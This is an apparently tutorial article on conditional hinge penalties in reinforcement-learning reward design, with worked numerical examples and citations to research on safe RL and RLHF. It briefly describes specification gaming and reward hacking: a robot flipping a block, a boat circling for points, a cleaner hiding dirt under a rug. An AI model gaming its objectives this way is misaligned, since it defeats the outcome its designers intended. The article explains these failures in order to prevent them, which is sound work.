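# Conditional penalties in reward design: stopping an optimiser from sacrificing secondary objectives

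## What a conditional penalty is and what it is meant to prevent

A conditional penalty is a term in the score of an automated decision system that stays at zero unless some secondary quantity gets worse, and then grows as it worsens. For example, a designer who trains a delivery robot for speed can add a penalty for every unit of fuel above what the robot burns today. Burning less than today earns no reward. The penalty is meant to stop the robot from burning more fuel to go faster, without also training it to pursue fuel savings that the designer never wanted. Optimisation textbooks call such terms soft constraints or penalty functions, and designers now use them in heating control, simulated medicine and the training of language models.

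### Agents, rewards and costs

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving numerical scores, called rewards. The system is the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a policy as the rule the agent uses to turn its current state into an action. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, such as a delivery round or a conversation with a chatbot. Training adjusts the policy to make the expected total reward over an episode as high as possible.

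Control engineers describe the same set-up with costs instead of rewards and minimise the total. The two forms are equivalent, since a cost is a reward with its sign reversed. Costs are more convenient here because the aim is to reduce minutes and fuel.

A reward function has to express the whole task as a single number. Much of the field works from what Murphy presents as the "reward hypothesis", the idea that goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. Murphy notes that whether this is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes. In practice, an optimiser loses no reward by sacrificing anything the number leaves out.

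Designers usually start with a primary objective, the quantity they mainly want to improve, and secondary metrics that should not get worse in the process. *ACT* (2025), a paper on ranking videos for recommendation, describes its problem in almost the same terms, with one primary metric, several secondary metrics and a "guardrail" level for each secondary one. Its method looks for the smallest adjustments to the ranking formula that bring every secondary metric up to its guardrail, so that the ranking stays close to the original. A secondary metric gets no extra credit for rising far above its guardrail. Conditional penalties have the same asymmetry, but build it into the score itself.

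### What a single objective leaves out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the others, so an agent may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage at its task. The paper suggests that the designer really wanted something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

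A penalty for breaking the vase protects only the vase. Amodei and colleagues point out that a real room contains many other things that could be damaged, from electrical sockets to the paint on the walls, and that listing and penalising every possible disruption may not be feasible. A conditional penalty has the same limitation, because it covers only the quantities that somebody thought to measure.

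In the vase story, the robot does move the box, which is its main task. A different failure occurs when the score for the main task is unreliable. Designers can seldom measure exactly what they want, so they use a proxy, a measurable stand-in. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a simulated cleaning robot whose sensor counts the floor squares that do not look dirty. The robot can raise the sensor reading by carrying dirt to a bin or by covering the dirt with a rug.

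Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once somebody optimises it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the observation about British monetary policy in 1975. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how this happens in training. Early on, a high proxy reward goes along with actual quality. With further optimisation, the model starts producing unfamiliar outputs for which the proxy no longer tracks quality and superficial features dominate the score.

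Specification gaming occurs when an agent uses such a gap to satisfy the letter of the objective without achieving the outcome the designer intended. The definition comes from *Specification gaming* (2020) by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, who had by then collected around 60 examples. Two of these are relevant to penalties.

In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller specification would also have required the top face to be above the bottom face, and the red block to line up with the blue one. A designer could write both requirements as penalties, but would have to think of them first, and most people would notice they were missing only after seeing the agent flip the block.

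The other example is a boat-racing game in which the agent received extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to go round in circles, hitting the same blocks over and over instead of racing. Because the reward for this secondary objective had no limit, it displaced the main task. A conditional penalty for hitting too few blocks would have stopped applying once the boat had hit enough of them, so further circling would not have increased its reward. The agent might still not have learned to finish the race.

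### The general form

Written as a cost, the total for one episode is

> episode cost = primary cost + sum over secondary metrics of weight × max(0, metric − reference level − tolerance)

The reference level is the value from which worsening is measured. It may be a fixed limit or an existing system's score. The tolerance is the amount of worsening the designer leaves unpenalised, which may be zero. The function max(0, x), often called a hinge, is zero when x is negative and equals x otherwise. The weight converts each unit of worsening beyond the tolerance into units of the primary cost. For a metric where higher is better, such as accuracy, the subtraction is reversed. In a reward, the whole sum is negated.

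*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) describes a heating and ventilation controller that closely fits this form. Every five minutes, the controller minimises the modelled energy and carbon cost of running a building plus a penalty, which is a weight times the number of degrees by which each zone would leave its comfort band. The penalty has two hinges for each zone, one for too cold and one for too warm. Between them it is zero, so the controller gains nothing by using energy to move a room from the edge of the band to the middle. The weight is in watts per degree, so at a weight of 10,000, avoiding one degree of discomfort in one zone is worth up to 10,000 watts.

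Published penalties often differ from this pattern in some detail. *Hyperparameter Trajectory Inference with Conditional Lagrangian Optimal Transport* (2026) uses a simulated cancer treatment in which the side effect of interest is a change in the patient's count of natural killer cells, a type of immune cell. The reference level is the starting count and the tolerance is 1%. However, the penalty applies equally to rises and falls in the count. Once the change passes 1%, the penalty also applies to the whole change and not only the excess, so it jumps at the threshold. The paper calls this a hinge mechanism, but with a weight of 5, a deviation of 1.1% gives a penalty of 0.055, whereas a true hinge would give 0.005.

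The general form adds its terms, but Shabka, Enrico and colleagues (2022) multiplied theirs in *One-shot, Offline and Production-Scalable PID Optimisation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They tuned the controllers of real optical switches, which steer beams of light between fibres, and wanted to limit how long a beam takes to settle and how far it overshoots. Each metric contributes a factor of 1 up to its threshold, and the ratio of measurement to threshold above it. The agent minimises the product of these factors. With thresholds of 20 milliseconds for settling and 5 millimetres for overshoot, an overshoot of 10 millimetres gives a factor of 2. Settling in 10 milliseconds instead of 20 doesn't reduce the product, because the settling factor is already 1 at 20 milliseconds.

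The stated reason for using a product was that an agent could not "cheat" by improving some metrics at the expense of others. This is true once one of the two metrics is within its threshold. While both are over, the agent can still trade one for the other, because halving one ratio and doubling the other leaves the product unchanged, provided neither falls below 1. The protection comes from the flat part of each factor, where improving the metric further does not change the product, and depends less on multiplication than the paper implies.

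### A worked example

Suppose a delivery agent currently takes 100 minutes to complete its round and uses 50 units of fuel. Training finds three alternatives. Plan P is somewhat faster and uses slightly more fuel, plan Q is much faster and uses considerably more, and plan R is slightly slower but uses little fuel. The table gives each plan's score under three rules, where lower is better. The last column uses a conditional penalty with a reference level of 50, no tolerance and a weight of 4.

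| Plan | Minutes | Fuel | Time alone | Time + 4 × fuel | Time + 4 × fuel above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 100 | 50 | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| P | 90 | 50.5 | 90 | 292 | 92 |
| Q | 80 | 58 | 80 | 312 | 112 |
| R | 103 | 45 | 103 | 283 | 103 |

If the reward counts only time, the agent chooses plan Q and burns 16% more fuel, which is a milder version of the vase problem. The weighted sum penalises every unit of fuel from the first, so the agent no longer chooses Q. But saving fuel now improves the score, so an agent trained to deliver faster chooses R, which is slower than what it was already doing. Under the conditional penalty, R gets no credit for the fuel it saves, Q gets a penalty of 32 for its 8 extra units, P gets a penalty of 2 for its extra half unit, and P scores best.

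Any weight between 2.5 and 20, not just 4, makes plan Q worse than the present plan and plan P better. With a weight w, Q's total is 80 + 8w, which is more than the present plan's 100 when w is above 2.5. P's total is 90 + 0.5w, which is less than 100 when w is below 20.

Q saves 20 minutes for 8 extra units of fuel, or 2.5 minutes per unit, while P saves 10 minutes for half a unit, or 20 minutes per unit. A fuel weight between 2.5 and 20 minutes per unit therefore rejects Q and accepts P. The simplest reason a moderate weight can block a large trade and allow a small one is that the first bit of extra fuel often saves a lot of time and later additions save less. If every unit saved the same amount of time, a given weight would either accept both plans or reject both.

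A better weight would only partly fix the weighted sum. With a fuel weight of 2, P ranks first at 191, ahead of R at 193, Q at 196 and the present plan at 200. But Q and R still count as improvements on the present plan, so an agent that never discovered P would move to R. Rejecting Q requires a fuel weight above 2.5 minutes per unit, while rejecting R, which gives up 3 minutes to save 5 units, requires a weight below 0.6, so no single weight rejects both. The conditional penalty rejects both by applying one weight to fuel above the reference level and a weight of zero to fuel below it.

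This is only an advantage if saving fuel is worth no extra time. A company that would give up 4 minutes to save a unit of fuel should prefer plan R. For that company, the weighted sum is correct and the conditional penalty wastes money. The conditional form suits a designer who considers present fuel use acceptable and wants to keep it as it is.

If the weight is below about 1.33, the conditional penalty is too weak to rule out Q, which again scores best. Above 20, the penalty on even P's half unit outweighs its benefit, so the agent stays with the present plan and gives up a ten-minute saving to avoid using 1% more fuel. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) describes the same two failures for soft constraints in general, and the range of workable weights in its example is much narrower. The example fits a line to predict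 job applicants' ability, with a penalty on the difference in average error between two groups. A weight of about 4.9 held the average difference to 0.1. Half that weight let it grow well beyond 0.1, and double the weight made the predictions needlessly inaccurate. The researchers could see this because they had invented the applicants and could generate as many as they liked, which an ordinary user cannot do. The relevant threshold is called the shadow price, which is how much the primary objective would gain from one more unit of slack in the limit.

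If the designer adds a tolerance that exempts the first unit of extra fuel from the penalty, P is not penalised at any weight, and the weight above which Q scores worse than the present plan rises from 2.5 to about 2.9.

This arithmetic assumes that the agent's fuel gauge is correct and that only time and fuel matter. If the gauge reads 51 on plan Q when the true figure is 58, Q's cost drops to 84, it beats P, and the agent burns the 8 extra units. There might also be another plan that takes 85 minutes and exactly 50 units of fuel because the agent throws the parcels over the fence. When the gauge is accurate, that plan has the lowest cost, 85, and increasing the fuel weight won't change that.

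## Design choices: reference level, shape and timing

The general form does not specify where worsening starts to count, how fast the penalty grows, over what period the designer measures worsening, or how several metrics combine. Each of these choices changes which plans score well, and the effect is not always obvious from the formula.

### Reference level

A fixed limit suits a requirement that has its own justification, such as a comfort band or a temperature that strains metal pipes. The limit can still vary over time. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to run a simulated nuclear plant whose temperature limits changed during the episode, and included the current limits in its observations.

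If a fixed limit is looser than present performance, the optimiser can worsen the secondary objective up to that limit without penalty. Shabka and colleagues penalised every millisecond of settling time in their optical switches, but penalised overshoot only above 5 millimetres. The trained controllers settled 22% faster on average than the old ones but overshot further. The researchers considered this an acceptable trade because every overshoot stayed under 5 millimetres. To keep overshoot from increasing, they would have had to use the old controllers' overshoot as the reference.

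Medical regulators take an existing product as the reference when they ask whether a new drug is "non-inferior" to an older one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, applied the idea to updates of diagnostic software. Under their definition, an update is acceptable if

> new score ≥ reference score − margin, on every metric, and new score > reference score on at least one

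The margin is a tolerance. This is a rule for approving updates rather than a penalty, but it raises the same question of which version to compare with.

Comparing each policy with the previous version permits drift. Suppose the delivery robot's reference is the fuel use of its previous policy, with a tolerance of 1%, and each update uses the whole tolerance. After 15 updates the robot burns 50 × 1.01^15, or about 58 units, as much as plan Q. After 50 updates it burns 82 units, 64% more than at the start, and no update has incurred a penalty. Setting the tolerance to zero only partly solves the problem. An update that raises fuel use is then penalised, but only once, because the next update is compared with the new level, whereas with a fixed reference the penalty recurs in every episode.

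Feng and colleagues simulated this kind of drift with two metrics, sensitivity (the share of ill patients the software detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). The margin was 0.05 for both. Each proposed update lowered one metric by half a margin and raised the other by a quarter of a margin. The metrics switched roles with each update, so after two updates both were 0.0125 lower. A policy that compared each update with the latest approved version consistently let both metrics fall significantly below their starting values. Drug researchers call this "bio-creep".

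Always comparing with the original version prevents that, but it lets the software lose any later gains. In another simulation, the proposals improved for fifteen rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of worsening and ten of improving. The policy that compared them with the original version behaved much like one that approved everything, and it had the worst results. Requiring each update to be acceptable against every previously approved version avoids both problems. In a penalty, the nearest equivalent is to set the reference at the best level so far. But the best of many noisy measurements is partly luck, so this reference can be stricter than anything a policy has reliably achieved.

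Training runs often use both fixed and moving references. *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) holds the cost limit fixed but also caps how differently each new policy may act from the one before. That cap slows change without limiting how far the policy eventually moves. Research on side effects adds another reference, the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing.

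### Shape

*CSPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with safety limits, writes penalty methods in a common form, where the designer minimises

> −(expected reward) + weight × φ(expected cost − limit)

and φ is any function that is zero up to the limit and never negative. The choice of φ decides how a small excess compares with a large one. The table applies six shapes to the delivery plans from the worked example, with x standing for fuel use minus 50. Lower totals are better. The last two shapes go below zero inside the limit, so they are not conditional penalties in the strict sense.

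| Shape | Present (100 min, 50 fuel) | P (90 min, 50.5 fuel) | Q (80 min, 58 fuel) | R (103 min, 45 fuel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step: 15 if x > 0 | 100 | 105 | 95 | 103 |
| Hinge: 4 × max(0, x) | 100 | 92 | 112 | 103 |
| Squared hinge: max(0, x)² | 100 | 90.25 | 144 | 103 |
| Product: minutes × max(1, fuel/50) | 100 | 90.9 | 92.8 | 103 |
| Leaky hinge: 4x above zero, 0.8x below | 100 | 92 | 112 | 99 |
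| CELU, weight 4, α = 1 | 100 | 92 | 112 | 99.0 |

A **step** penalty of 15 for any worsening rejects the small trade, P, and accepts the large one, Q. Changing the size of the penalty would not fix this, because it doesn't increase as a plan goes further over the limit. P and Q always incur the same penalty, so Q stays ten minutes ahead.

A step penalty suits a requirement about how often something happens. Sun and colleagues wanted a high probability that the plant would stay within its temperature limits for a whole run. Their cost is 1 at each time step when a temperature is out of bounds and 0 otherwise. The expected total over a run is therefore the expected number of violations, and the probability of at least one violation cannot exceed it. Keeping the expected total small keeps that probability small, although the bound is cautious because one long excursion counts many times. The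 cost doesn't measure how far the temperature strayed, so the researchers had to report that separately.

A **hinge** penalty increases by the same amount for each unit of excess, so it suits a designer who can say how much a unit of worsening should count.

**Squared and cubed hinges** penalise large violations heavily and small ones very little. In the table, squaring gives P a penalty of 0.25 for its half-unit violation and Q a penalty of 64 for its 8-unit violation. This works well if small violations are harmless. If the limit is meant literally, it is a weakness that the penalty rises so slowly at first, because the optimiser can usually gain by going slightly over. *CSPO* notes that smooth penalties of this kind typically match a hard limit only as the weight goes to infinity.

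Varnai and Dimarogonas (2019), in *Prescribed Performance Control Guided Policy Improvement for Satisfying Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*, used a cubed hinge. Their simulated robot had to reach a goal quickly without hitting an obstacle, and to do both with a safety margin of at least 0.05. The penalty was

> weight × (0.05 − margin)³ if the margin is below 0.05, and 0 otherwise

The weight rose from 2 to 2,000 during training. In the run shown, the robot arrived after 4.5 seconds with a margin of 0.046, which was 0.004 short of the required 0.05. At a weight of 2,000, that shortfall adds only about 0.0001 to the cost, whereas a plain hinge would have added 8. The robot still completed its task because the required margin worked as a negative tolerance, so the penalty began before actual failure. A designer who uses a squared or cubed hinge should probably place the reference inside the true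 limit.

More recent evidence also favours the linear penalty when the aim is to meet many limits. *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach* (2026) trained a network to classify handwritten digits while keeping its error in redrawing each image below a limit. With squared penalties, it was hard to get the network to meet a large number of these limits, even at large initial weights. In nearly every comparison, some setting of the linear penalty gave better classification and met more limits. The exception was a setting at which the squared penalty had so little effect that the network was trained almost as if there were no limits.

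**Two streams.** Gao and colleagues combined the two shapes. They first rescale the violation to a number F and then use

> penalty = α × max(0, F) + (1 − α) × max(0, F)²

with α = 1 when F is at most ½, α = ½ when F is between ½ and 1, and α = 0 above 1. The boundaries follow from the algebra. The square of F climbs more steeply than F itself once F passes ½, and is larger than F once F passes 1. Close to the limit the straight line therefore pushes harder, and far from it the square does. In one simulated navigation task, the combination worked better than either part alone.

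When F passes ½, the switch lowers the penalty from 0.5 to 0.375, so a violation of 0.51 is penalised less than one of 0.49. Gao and colleagues train by following the slope, which does not jump at that point, so the policy still moves back towards the limit. An algorithm that ranked whole plans by their total objective value would choose the larger violation.

**Product.** Shabka and colleagues multiply factors of the form max(1, measurement/threshold). Applied to the delivery plans, with time counted from zero, this product ranks P first. But it also scores Q as an improvement on the present plan, because Q takes 20% less time for 16% more fuel. A product has no weight for adjusting how much fuel counts relative to time, but raising the fuel factor to a power restores some control. Squaring it gives P a score of 91.8 and Q a score of 107.6, so Q is no longer an improvement.

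Shabka and colleagues suggest lowering a metric's threshold to give it priority. While both metrics are over their thresholds, this multiplies every plan's score by the same constant and leaves the ranking unchanged. A lower threshold can change the ranking only by making the metric count at levels where it would otherwise have stopped counting.

A penalty can follow a smooth curve that continues below the limit, instead of a hinge, whose slope changes abruptly at the limit. Training algorithms improve a policy by following the slope of its score, and the best policy often lies at the limit, so a policy trained with a hinge can swing back and forth across it. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) uses a small reward for staying inside the limit to try to steady the policy.

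The simplest such function is the leaky hinge, which continues below the limit as a shallower straight line, so the reward for slack grows without limit. Suppose the delivery robot finds a plan that takes 110 minutes and uses 25 units of fuel. With the leaky hinge in the table, the robot earns 20 for the fuel it saves, so the plan scores 90 and beats P's 92, even though it is slower than making no change. Hazra and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that has to reach a rock on the far side of a pond. If the robot earns too much for keeping away from the water, it never reaches the rock.

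Their solution is a curve that flattens out, called CELU:

> CELU(x) = x if x ≥ 0, and α × (exp(x/α) − 1) if x < 0

The reward for slack cannot exceed α times the weight. With α = 1 and a weight of 4, the 110-minute plan earns just under 4 and scores 106, so the robot no longer chooses it. Plan R still scores 99, slightly better than the present plan, so the weighted sum's problem partly remains. With α = 0.5, R scores 101 and is no longer an improvement.

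A large enough weight does not, in general, give this penalty the same solution as the hard limit, although Hazra and colleagues state a theorem that it does. Suppose that near the limit every extra unit of fuel saves 2 minutes, and the weight is 4. Just inside the limit, saving a little more fuel reduces the penalty by almost 4 per unit and adds only 2 minutes per unit, so the best plan uses less fuel than the limit allows. The gap is α × ln(4/2), or about 0.7 units when α is 1, and a larger weight widens it. The paper's experiments on two simulated running robots fit this account. Setting α to 0.1 gave higher rewards but frequent violations, while 0.5 kept costs down best but gave up some reward.

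A designer may want this kind of buffer for a safety limit, since it absorbs some of the noise in training, but it is a poor fit when slack has no value. The smooth version of Gao and colleagues' penalty has a similar property because it replaces max(0, F) with log(1 + exp(F)), which is about 0.69 at the limit and approaches zero only gradually inside it.

### Timing and averaging

The same hinge penalty can apply to each moment, to the total for an episode, or to an average over many episodes. The longer the window, the more the agent can offset a bad stretch with a good one.

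When a hinge penalty is applied at each step, safe steps cannot offset a violation. This suits limits on temperature or speed, where damage happens at the moment of excess. Varnai and Dimarogonas get a similar effect by applying their penalty once per run, to the smallest safety margin reached during the run.

Some quantities only make sense as totals. Altmann, Stein and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Quantum Circuit Design*, trained agents to build quantum circuits, which are sequences of operations on quantum bits, and wanted to discourage long ones. The agent receives its whole reward at the end, when the environment scores the circuit's accuracy (at most 1) and subtracts

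> max(0, (3 / 2σ) × (t − σ/3))

where t is the number of operations used and σ the number available. Using every operation costs 1, which wipes out the reward for a perfect circuit. The free allowance matters because an agent that paid for every operation from the first could do best by stopping immediately. (The paper's text puts the start of the penalty at two-thirds of the available operations, but the formula starts at one-third.) The drawback of charging at the end is that the agent gets no direct indication of which operations were wasteful.

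When the penalty covers several episodes, the designer must also choose whether to apply the hinge before or after averaging. Suppose the delivery robot uses 54 units of fuel in one episode and 46 in the next, against a reference of 50. The mean is 50, so the hinge of the mean is 0. The hinges for the separate episodes are 4 and 0, so their mean is 2. The mean of the hinges is never smaller than the hinge of the mean, and it is larger whenever some episodes are above the reference and others below.

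Language-model training has examples of both. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) trains a model to be helpful while limiting the harmfulness of its answers, and applies the hinge to the average:

> weight × max(0, average harm score − threshold)

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, apply it to each answer before averaging:

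> weight × average of max(0, harm score)

where a score above zero means that the answer is unsafe. They call the problem with the first approach "safety compensation". If a model gives one answer with a score of −10 and another with a score of 5, the average is −2.5 and the limit is satisfied, although one answer in two is unsafe. They also started training from a model whose average score was already acceptable but nearly half of whose answers were unsafe. A limit on the average produced no further improvement in safety, while hinges on individual answers reduced the number of unsafe ones.

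Peng and colleagues compared their method, which applies a hinge to each answer, with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits the average harm score. Both started from the same 7-billion-parameter model. Safe RLHF reached an average harm score of −12.5, far inside the limit, but 9% of its answers were still unsafe by the same scoring model, compared with 4% for the hinge method. Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of the hinge alone, but the methods also differ in how they set the weight. The weight in the hinge method never falls during training, which could account for part of the gain.

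*Certifiable Safe RLHF* defends the average by arguing that enforcing safety on every sample would mean optimising against the single worst violation, which it calls brittle. That objection applies to a strict limit on every answer, but the mean of the hinges is milder because a finite weight still allows an occasional small violation.

However, a hinge on single episodes also penalises variation that the robot cannot control. If fuel use on each delivery can be up to 4 units above or below its average for such reasons, a robot that averages exactly 50 is still penalised for every delivery above 50. To avoid the penalty altogether, it would have to average 46, even if the company only cares about its monthly fuel bill. A hinge on the mean is therefore the right choice for a budget, but the hinge should apply to each case when the concern is harm to a particular patient or user, because good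 results elsewhere do not compensate for that harm.

A limit can also deny credit for good performance without requiring anything at each step. In one of the heating controllers that Chen and colleagues trained, the rule that adjusts the weight depends only on mean discomfort over a round of training. The controller can therefore meet the limit despite a short spell of severe cold if the remaining hours are comfortable enough.

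If rare, severe violations are the main concern, the designer can average only the worst cases. *A Feasible Lyapunov Actor Penalty for Soft Actor Critic* (2026) compares a limit on the mean hinge with a limit on the average hinge over the worst quarter of the data. Suppose four equally common situations give hinge values of 0, 0, 0 and 8. The mean is 2 and the worst-quarter average is 8. If only the fourth situation occurs after training, the mean rises to 8. In general, a limit on the worst-quarter average also bounds the mean under any change that makes no situation more than four times as common. The same limit applied to the original mean gives a bound four times as high.

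### Units and several metrics

With several secondary metrics, the penalties need comparable units. Dividing each measurement by its own threshold, as Shabka and colleagues do, gives unitless ratios, so 1.1 means 10% over the threshold for both settling time and overshoot. Violations with equal ratios aren't necessarily equally serious, but a designer who adds the ratios without weights implicitly treats them as if they were.

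Rescaling by the data is more convenient but less stable. Gao and colleagues normalise violations across the current batch of experience, so the same excess may count as near the limit in one batch and far from it in another. Varnai and Dimarogonas's algorithm compares runs after rescaling costs to the range between the best and the worst, so a single run with an enormous penalty can stretch the range until all the reasonable runs have nearly the same rescaled cost. They replaced the worst cost with the cost at the 25th percentile, which keeps the better runs distinguishable.

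The designer must also decide whether to apply the hinge before or after adding the metrics together. Suppose a delivery plan uses 10% more fuel than its reference and makes 10% less noise. A pooled hinge, max(0, 10 − 10), gives no penalty, whereas separate hinges give 10 for fuel and 0 for noise. Pooling suits metrics that are interchangeable, such as fuel burned by two vans on one budget. Otherwise it reintroduces the trade-offs that the penalty was meant to prevent. *Hinge-Proximal Stochastic Gradient Methods for Convex Optimization with Functional Constraints* (2025) uses a separate hinge for each limit, so when there are very many limits, the algorithm can handle one per iteration instead of evaluating them all. Hazra and colleagues also apply their curve to each limit before adding, but because CELU goes below zero, slack on one limit can still offset a small violation of another, up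 to α per limit.

Another option is to penalise only the worst metric. Shabka and colleagues do this for the two axes along which each switch moves, using the larger ratio because a manufacturer has to guarantee performance on both. The agent's penalty then stays the same whether the better axis improves or deteriorates, as long as it doesn't become worse than the other.

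## How large the weight must be, and which trades it still allows

In the delivery example, the weight needed to block a plan depended on how many minutes it saved per extra unit of fuel. An example with a single variable shows where the thresholds lie.

Suppose an agent chooses a number x to minimise a primary loss of (x − 3)². With no penalty, it chooses x = 3. The secondary metric is x itself, where higher is worse, and the reference level is 1. Under a hard limit at 1, the agent would choose x = 1 and have a primary loss of 4.

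### The shadow price

The shadow price of a limit is the rate at which the best achievable primary cost falls as the limit loosens. For any limit b up to 3, the best cost is (b − 3)². At b = 1 the shadow price is 4. For example, loosening the limit from 1 to 1.01 lowers the cost from 4 to 3.9601, or about 4 per unit. The shadow price drops to 2 at a limit of 2 and to 0 at a limit of 3, where loosening the limit further no longer lowers the cost.

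A shadow price has the same units as a weight, primary cost per unit of the secondary metric, so a designer can compare the two directly. Rescaling the primary cost changes the shadow price, and therefore the weight needed. If the primary cost doubles to 2(x − 3)², the shadow price at 1 becomes 8, and a hinge of weight 4 that used to hold x at 1 now lets it rise to 2.

### Four scoring rules on the same problem

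The table gives the x that the agent chooses at each weight. The weighted sum is (x − 3)² + weight × x. The other columns add a penalty only above the reference level, except the last, which adds it only above 1.2.

| Weight | Weighted sum | Hinge | Squared hinge | Hinge with tolerance 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.43 | 1.2 |
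| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
| 99 | −46.5 | 1 | 1.02 | 1.2 |

With a hinge of weight w, the total above the reference level is (x − 3)² + w(x − 1), which is lowest at x = 3 − w/2. A weight of 2 gives x = 2 and a weight of 3 gives x = 1.5. At a weight of 4, x reaches 1, and it stays there at every larger weight. Below 1 the hinge is flat, so lowering x further would only raise the primary term, (x − 3)².

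The weighted sum also gives x = 3 − w/2, but it has no flat part to stop x at 1. At a weight of 5, x falls to 0.5 and the primary cost rises from 4 to 6.25, for an improvement beyond what the designer asked for. Only a weight of exactly 4 gives x = 1, so the designer would have to know the shadow price precisely, whereas the hinge needs only a weight that is high enough.

The squared hinge gives x = (3 + w)/(1 + w), so the excess over the reference level is 2/(1 + w). The excess is 0.4 at a weight of 4 and 0.02 at a weight of 99, and reducing it to 0.01 takes a weight of 199. It never reaches zero, because the squared hinge has zero slope at the reference level, where the primary cost is still falling by 4 per unit, so a small enough worsening is always worthwhile. At weights below 3, however, the squared hinge holds x lower than the plain hinge does, because it is steeper at large excesses.

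### The exact-penalty theorem

A penalty is exact if, at some finite weight, it has the same best solution as the hard limit. The hinge in the example is exact from a weight of 4. The general result, for costs, is:

> If the primary cost and all the secondary metrics are convex, and some choice keeps every metric strictly inside its limit, then the best solution under the hard limits also minimises primary cost + weight × sum of hinges, provided the weight is at least the largest shadow price.

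A function is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. In a convex problem with one limit, each further unit of violation gains no more than the unit before it. A violation of size v therefore gains at most the shadow price times v, while the hinge penalty is the weight times v. If the weight exceeds the shadow price, no violation of any size is worthwhile.

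When the weight equals the shadow price, violations can tie with stopping at the limit. For example, if every unit of worsening gained exactly 4, a weight of 4 would give all violations the same total as the limit. A weight slightly above the shadow price removes the ties.

*An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization* (Burke, 1991) traces the idea to the "big-M" method of linear programming in a 1953 textbook. Eremin proved a version for convex problems in 1966. *Non-Linear Programming Via Penalty Functions* (Zangwill, 1967) gives an algorithm that replaces a constrained problem with a sequence of unconstrained ones, each with a penalty for breaking the constraints. In the convex case (concave when maximising rewards), a single unconstrained problem is enough.

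Zangwill's analysis also gives a usable estimate of the weight. As Burke restates it, the designer needs one choice that is strictly inside every limit, and any weight above this value is then large enough:

> (primary cost of that choice − best primary cost under the limits + 1) / smallest slack

In the example, x = 0 has a primary cost of 9 and a slack of 1, so the bound is (9 − 4 + 1)/1 = 6. The designer doesn't know the best cost of 4 in advance, but can use any figure known to be no higher. The primary cost is a square and cannot be negative, so 0 is safe to use and gives a bound of 10. That is 2.5 times the necessary weight, but with a hinge the excess does no harm in this example. Researchers have measured shadow prices for a few systems, such as heated buildings, but this bound requires only one safe policy and a rough idea of the best possible performance.

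Han and Mangasarian (1979), in *Exact Penalty Functions in Nonlinear Programming*, worked out which penalty shapes have this property. Their penalties are zero when every limit is met and positive otherwise, and rise from the limit with a positive, finite slope. The hinge qualifies, as does a hinge plus a squared hinge, but the squared hinge alone does not. In the example, the combined penalty is exact from the same weight of 4 as the hinge alone, because only the slope at the limit affects that threshold.

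With several metrics, the weight needed depends on how the designer combines them. If two metrics have shadow prices of 4 and 3, separate hinges with a common weight need a weight of 4, the larger of the two. A penalty on only the worst violation, like the one Shabka and colleagues used for the two axes of an optical switch, needs a weight of 7, their sum, because the agent can worsen both metrics by one unit, gain 7, and be penalised for only one of them. This rule follows from Han and Mangasarian's general bound. A designer who switches from adding violations to taking the largest one should raise the weight accordingly.

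The results also cover non-convex problems, but only locally. Under suitable conditions, a large enough finite weight ensures that no small move away from the constrained solution lowers the total. A distant solution may still have a lower total.

### When no finite weight is enough

One of Han and Mangasarian's conditions is that some small adjustment would improve every metric that is currently at its limit. This can fail in ordinary situations, such as when the delivery robot already drives at its most fuel-efficient speed and any change would use more fuel. Suppose the reference level is 50 units of fuel, and that if the robot drives d units faster, the round takes 100 − 10d minutes and uses 50 + d² units of fuel.

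The first small increase in speed saves time but uses almost no extra fuel. An increase of 0.1 saves 1 minute for 0.01 units of fuel, or 100 minutes per unit, and an increase of 0.01 saves 1,000 minutes per unit. This ratio grows without limit as the increase shrinks, so the shadow price is infinite. With a hinge of weight w, the best increase in speed is 5/w. The robot uses 51.6 units of fuel at a weight of 4 and 50.06 at a weight of 20, but it never uses exactly 50 at any finite weight. The hinge acts like a squared hinge here because fuel use rises with the square of the change in speed.

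Burke gives the precise condition, called calmness. A problem is calm at a solution if nearby violations of size v never gain more than a fixed multiple of v. Near that solution, a finite exact weight exists if and only if the problem is calm. In the fuel example, raising the reference level to 51 restores calmness. The shadow price there is 5 minutes per unit, and any weight of 5 or more keeps the robot at 51.

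This problem is most likely when the designer sets the reference at the best level any policy has reached, because there may be no room for improvement. The remaining violation is often tiny, so the problem matters mainly when even a small violation is unacceptable.

### Three ways a small trade survives

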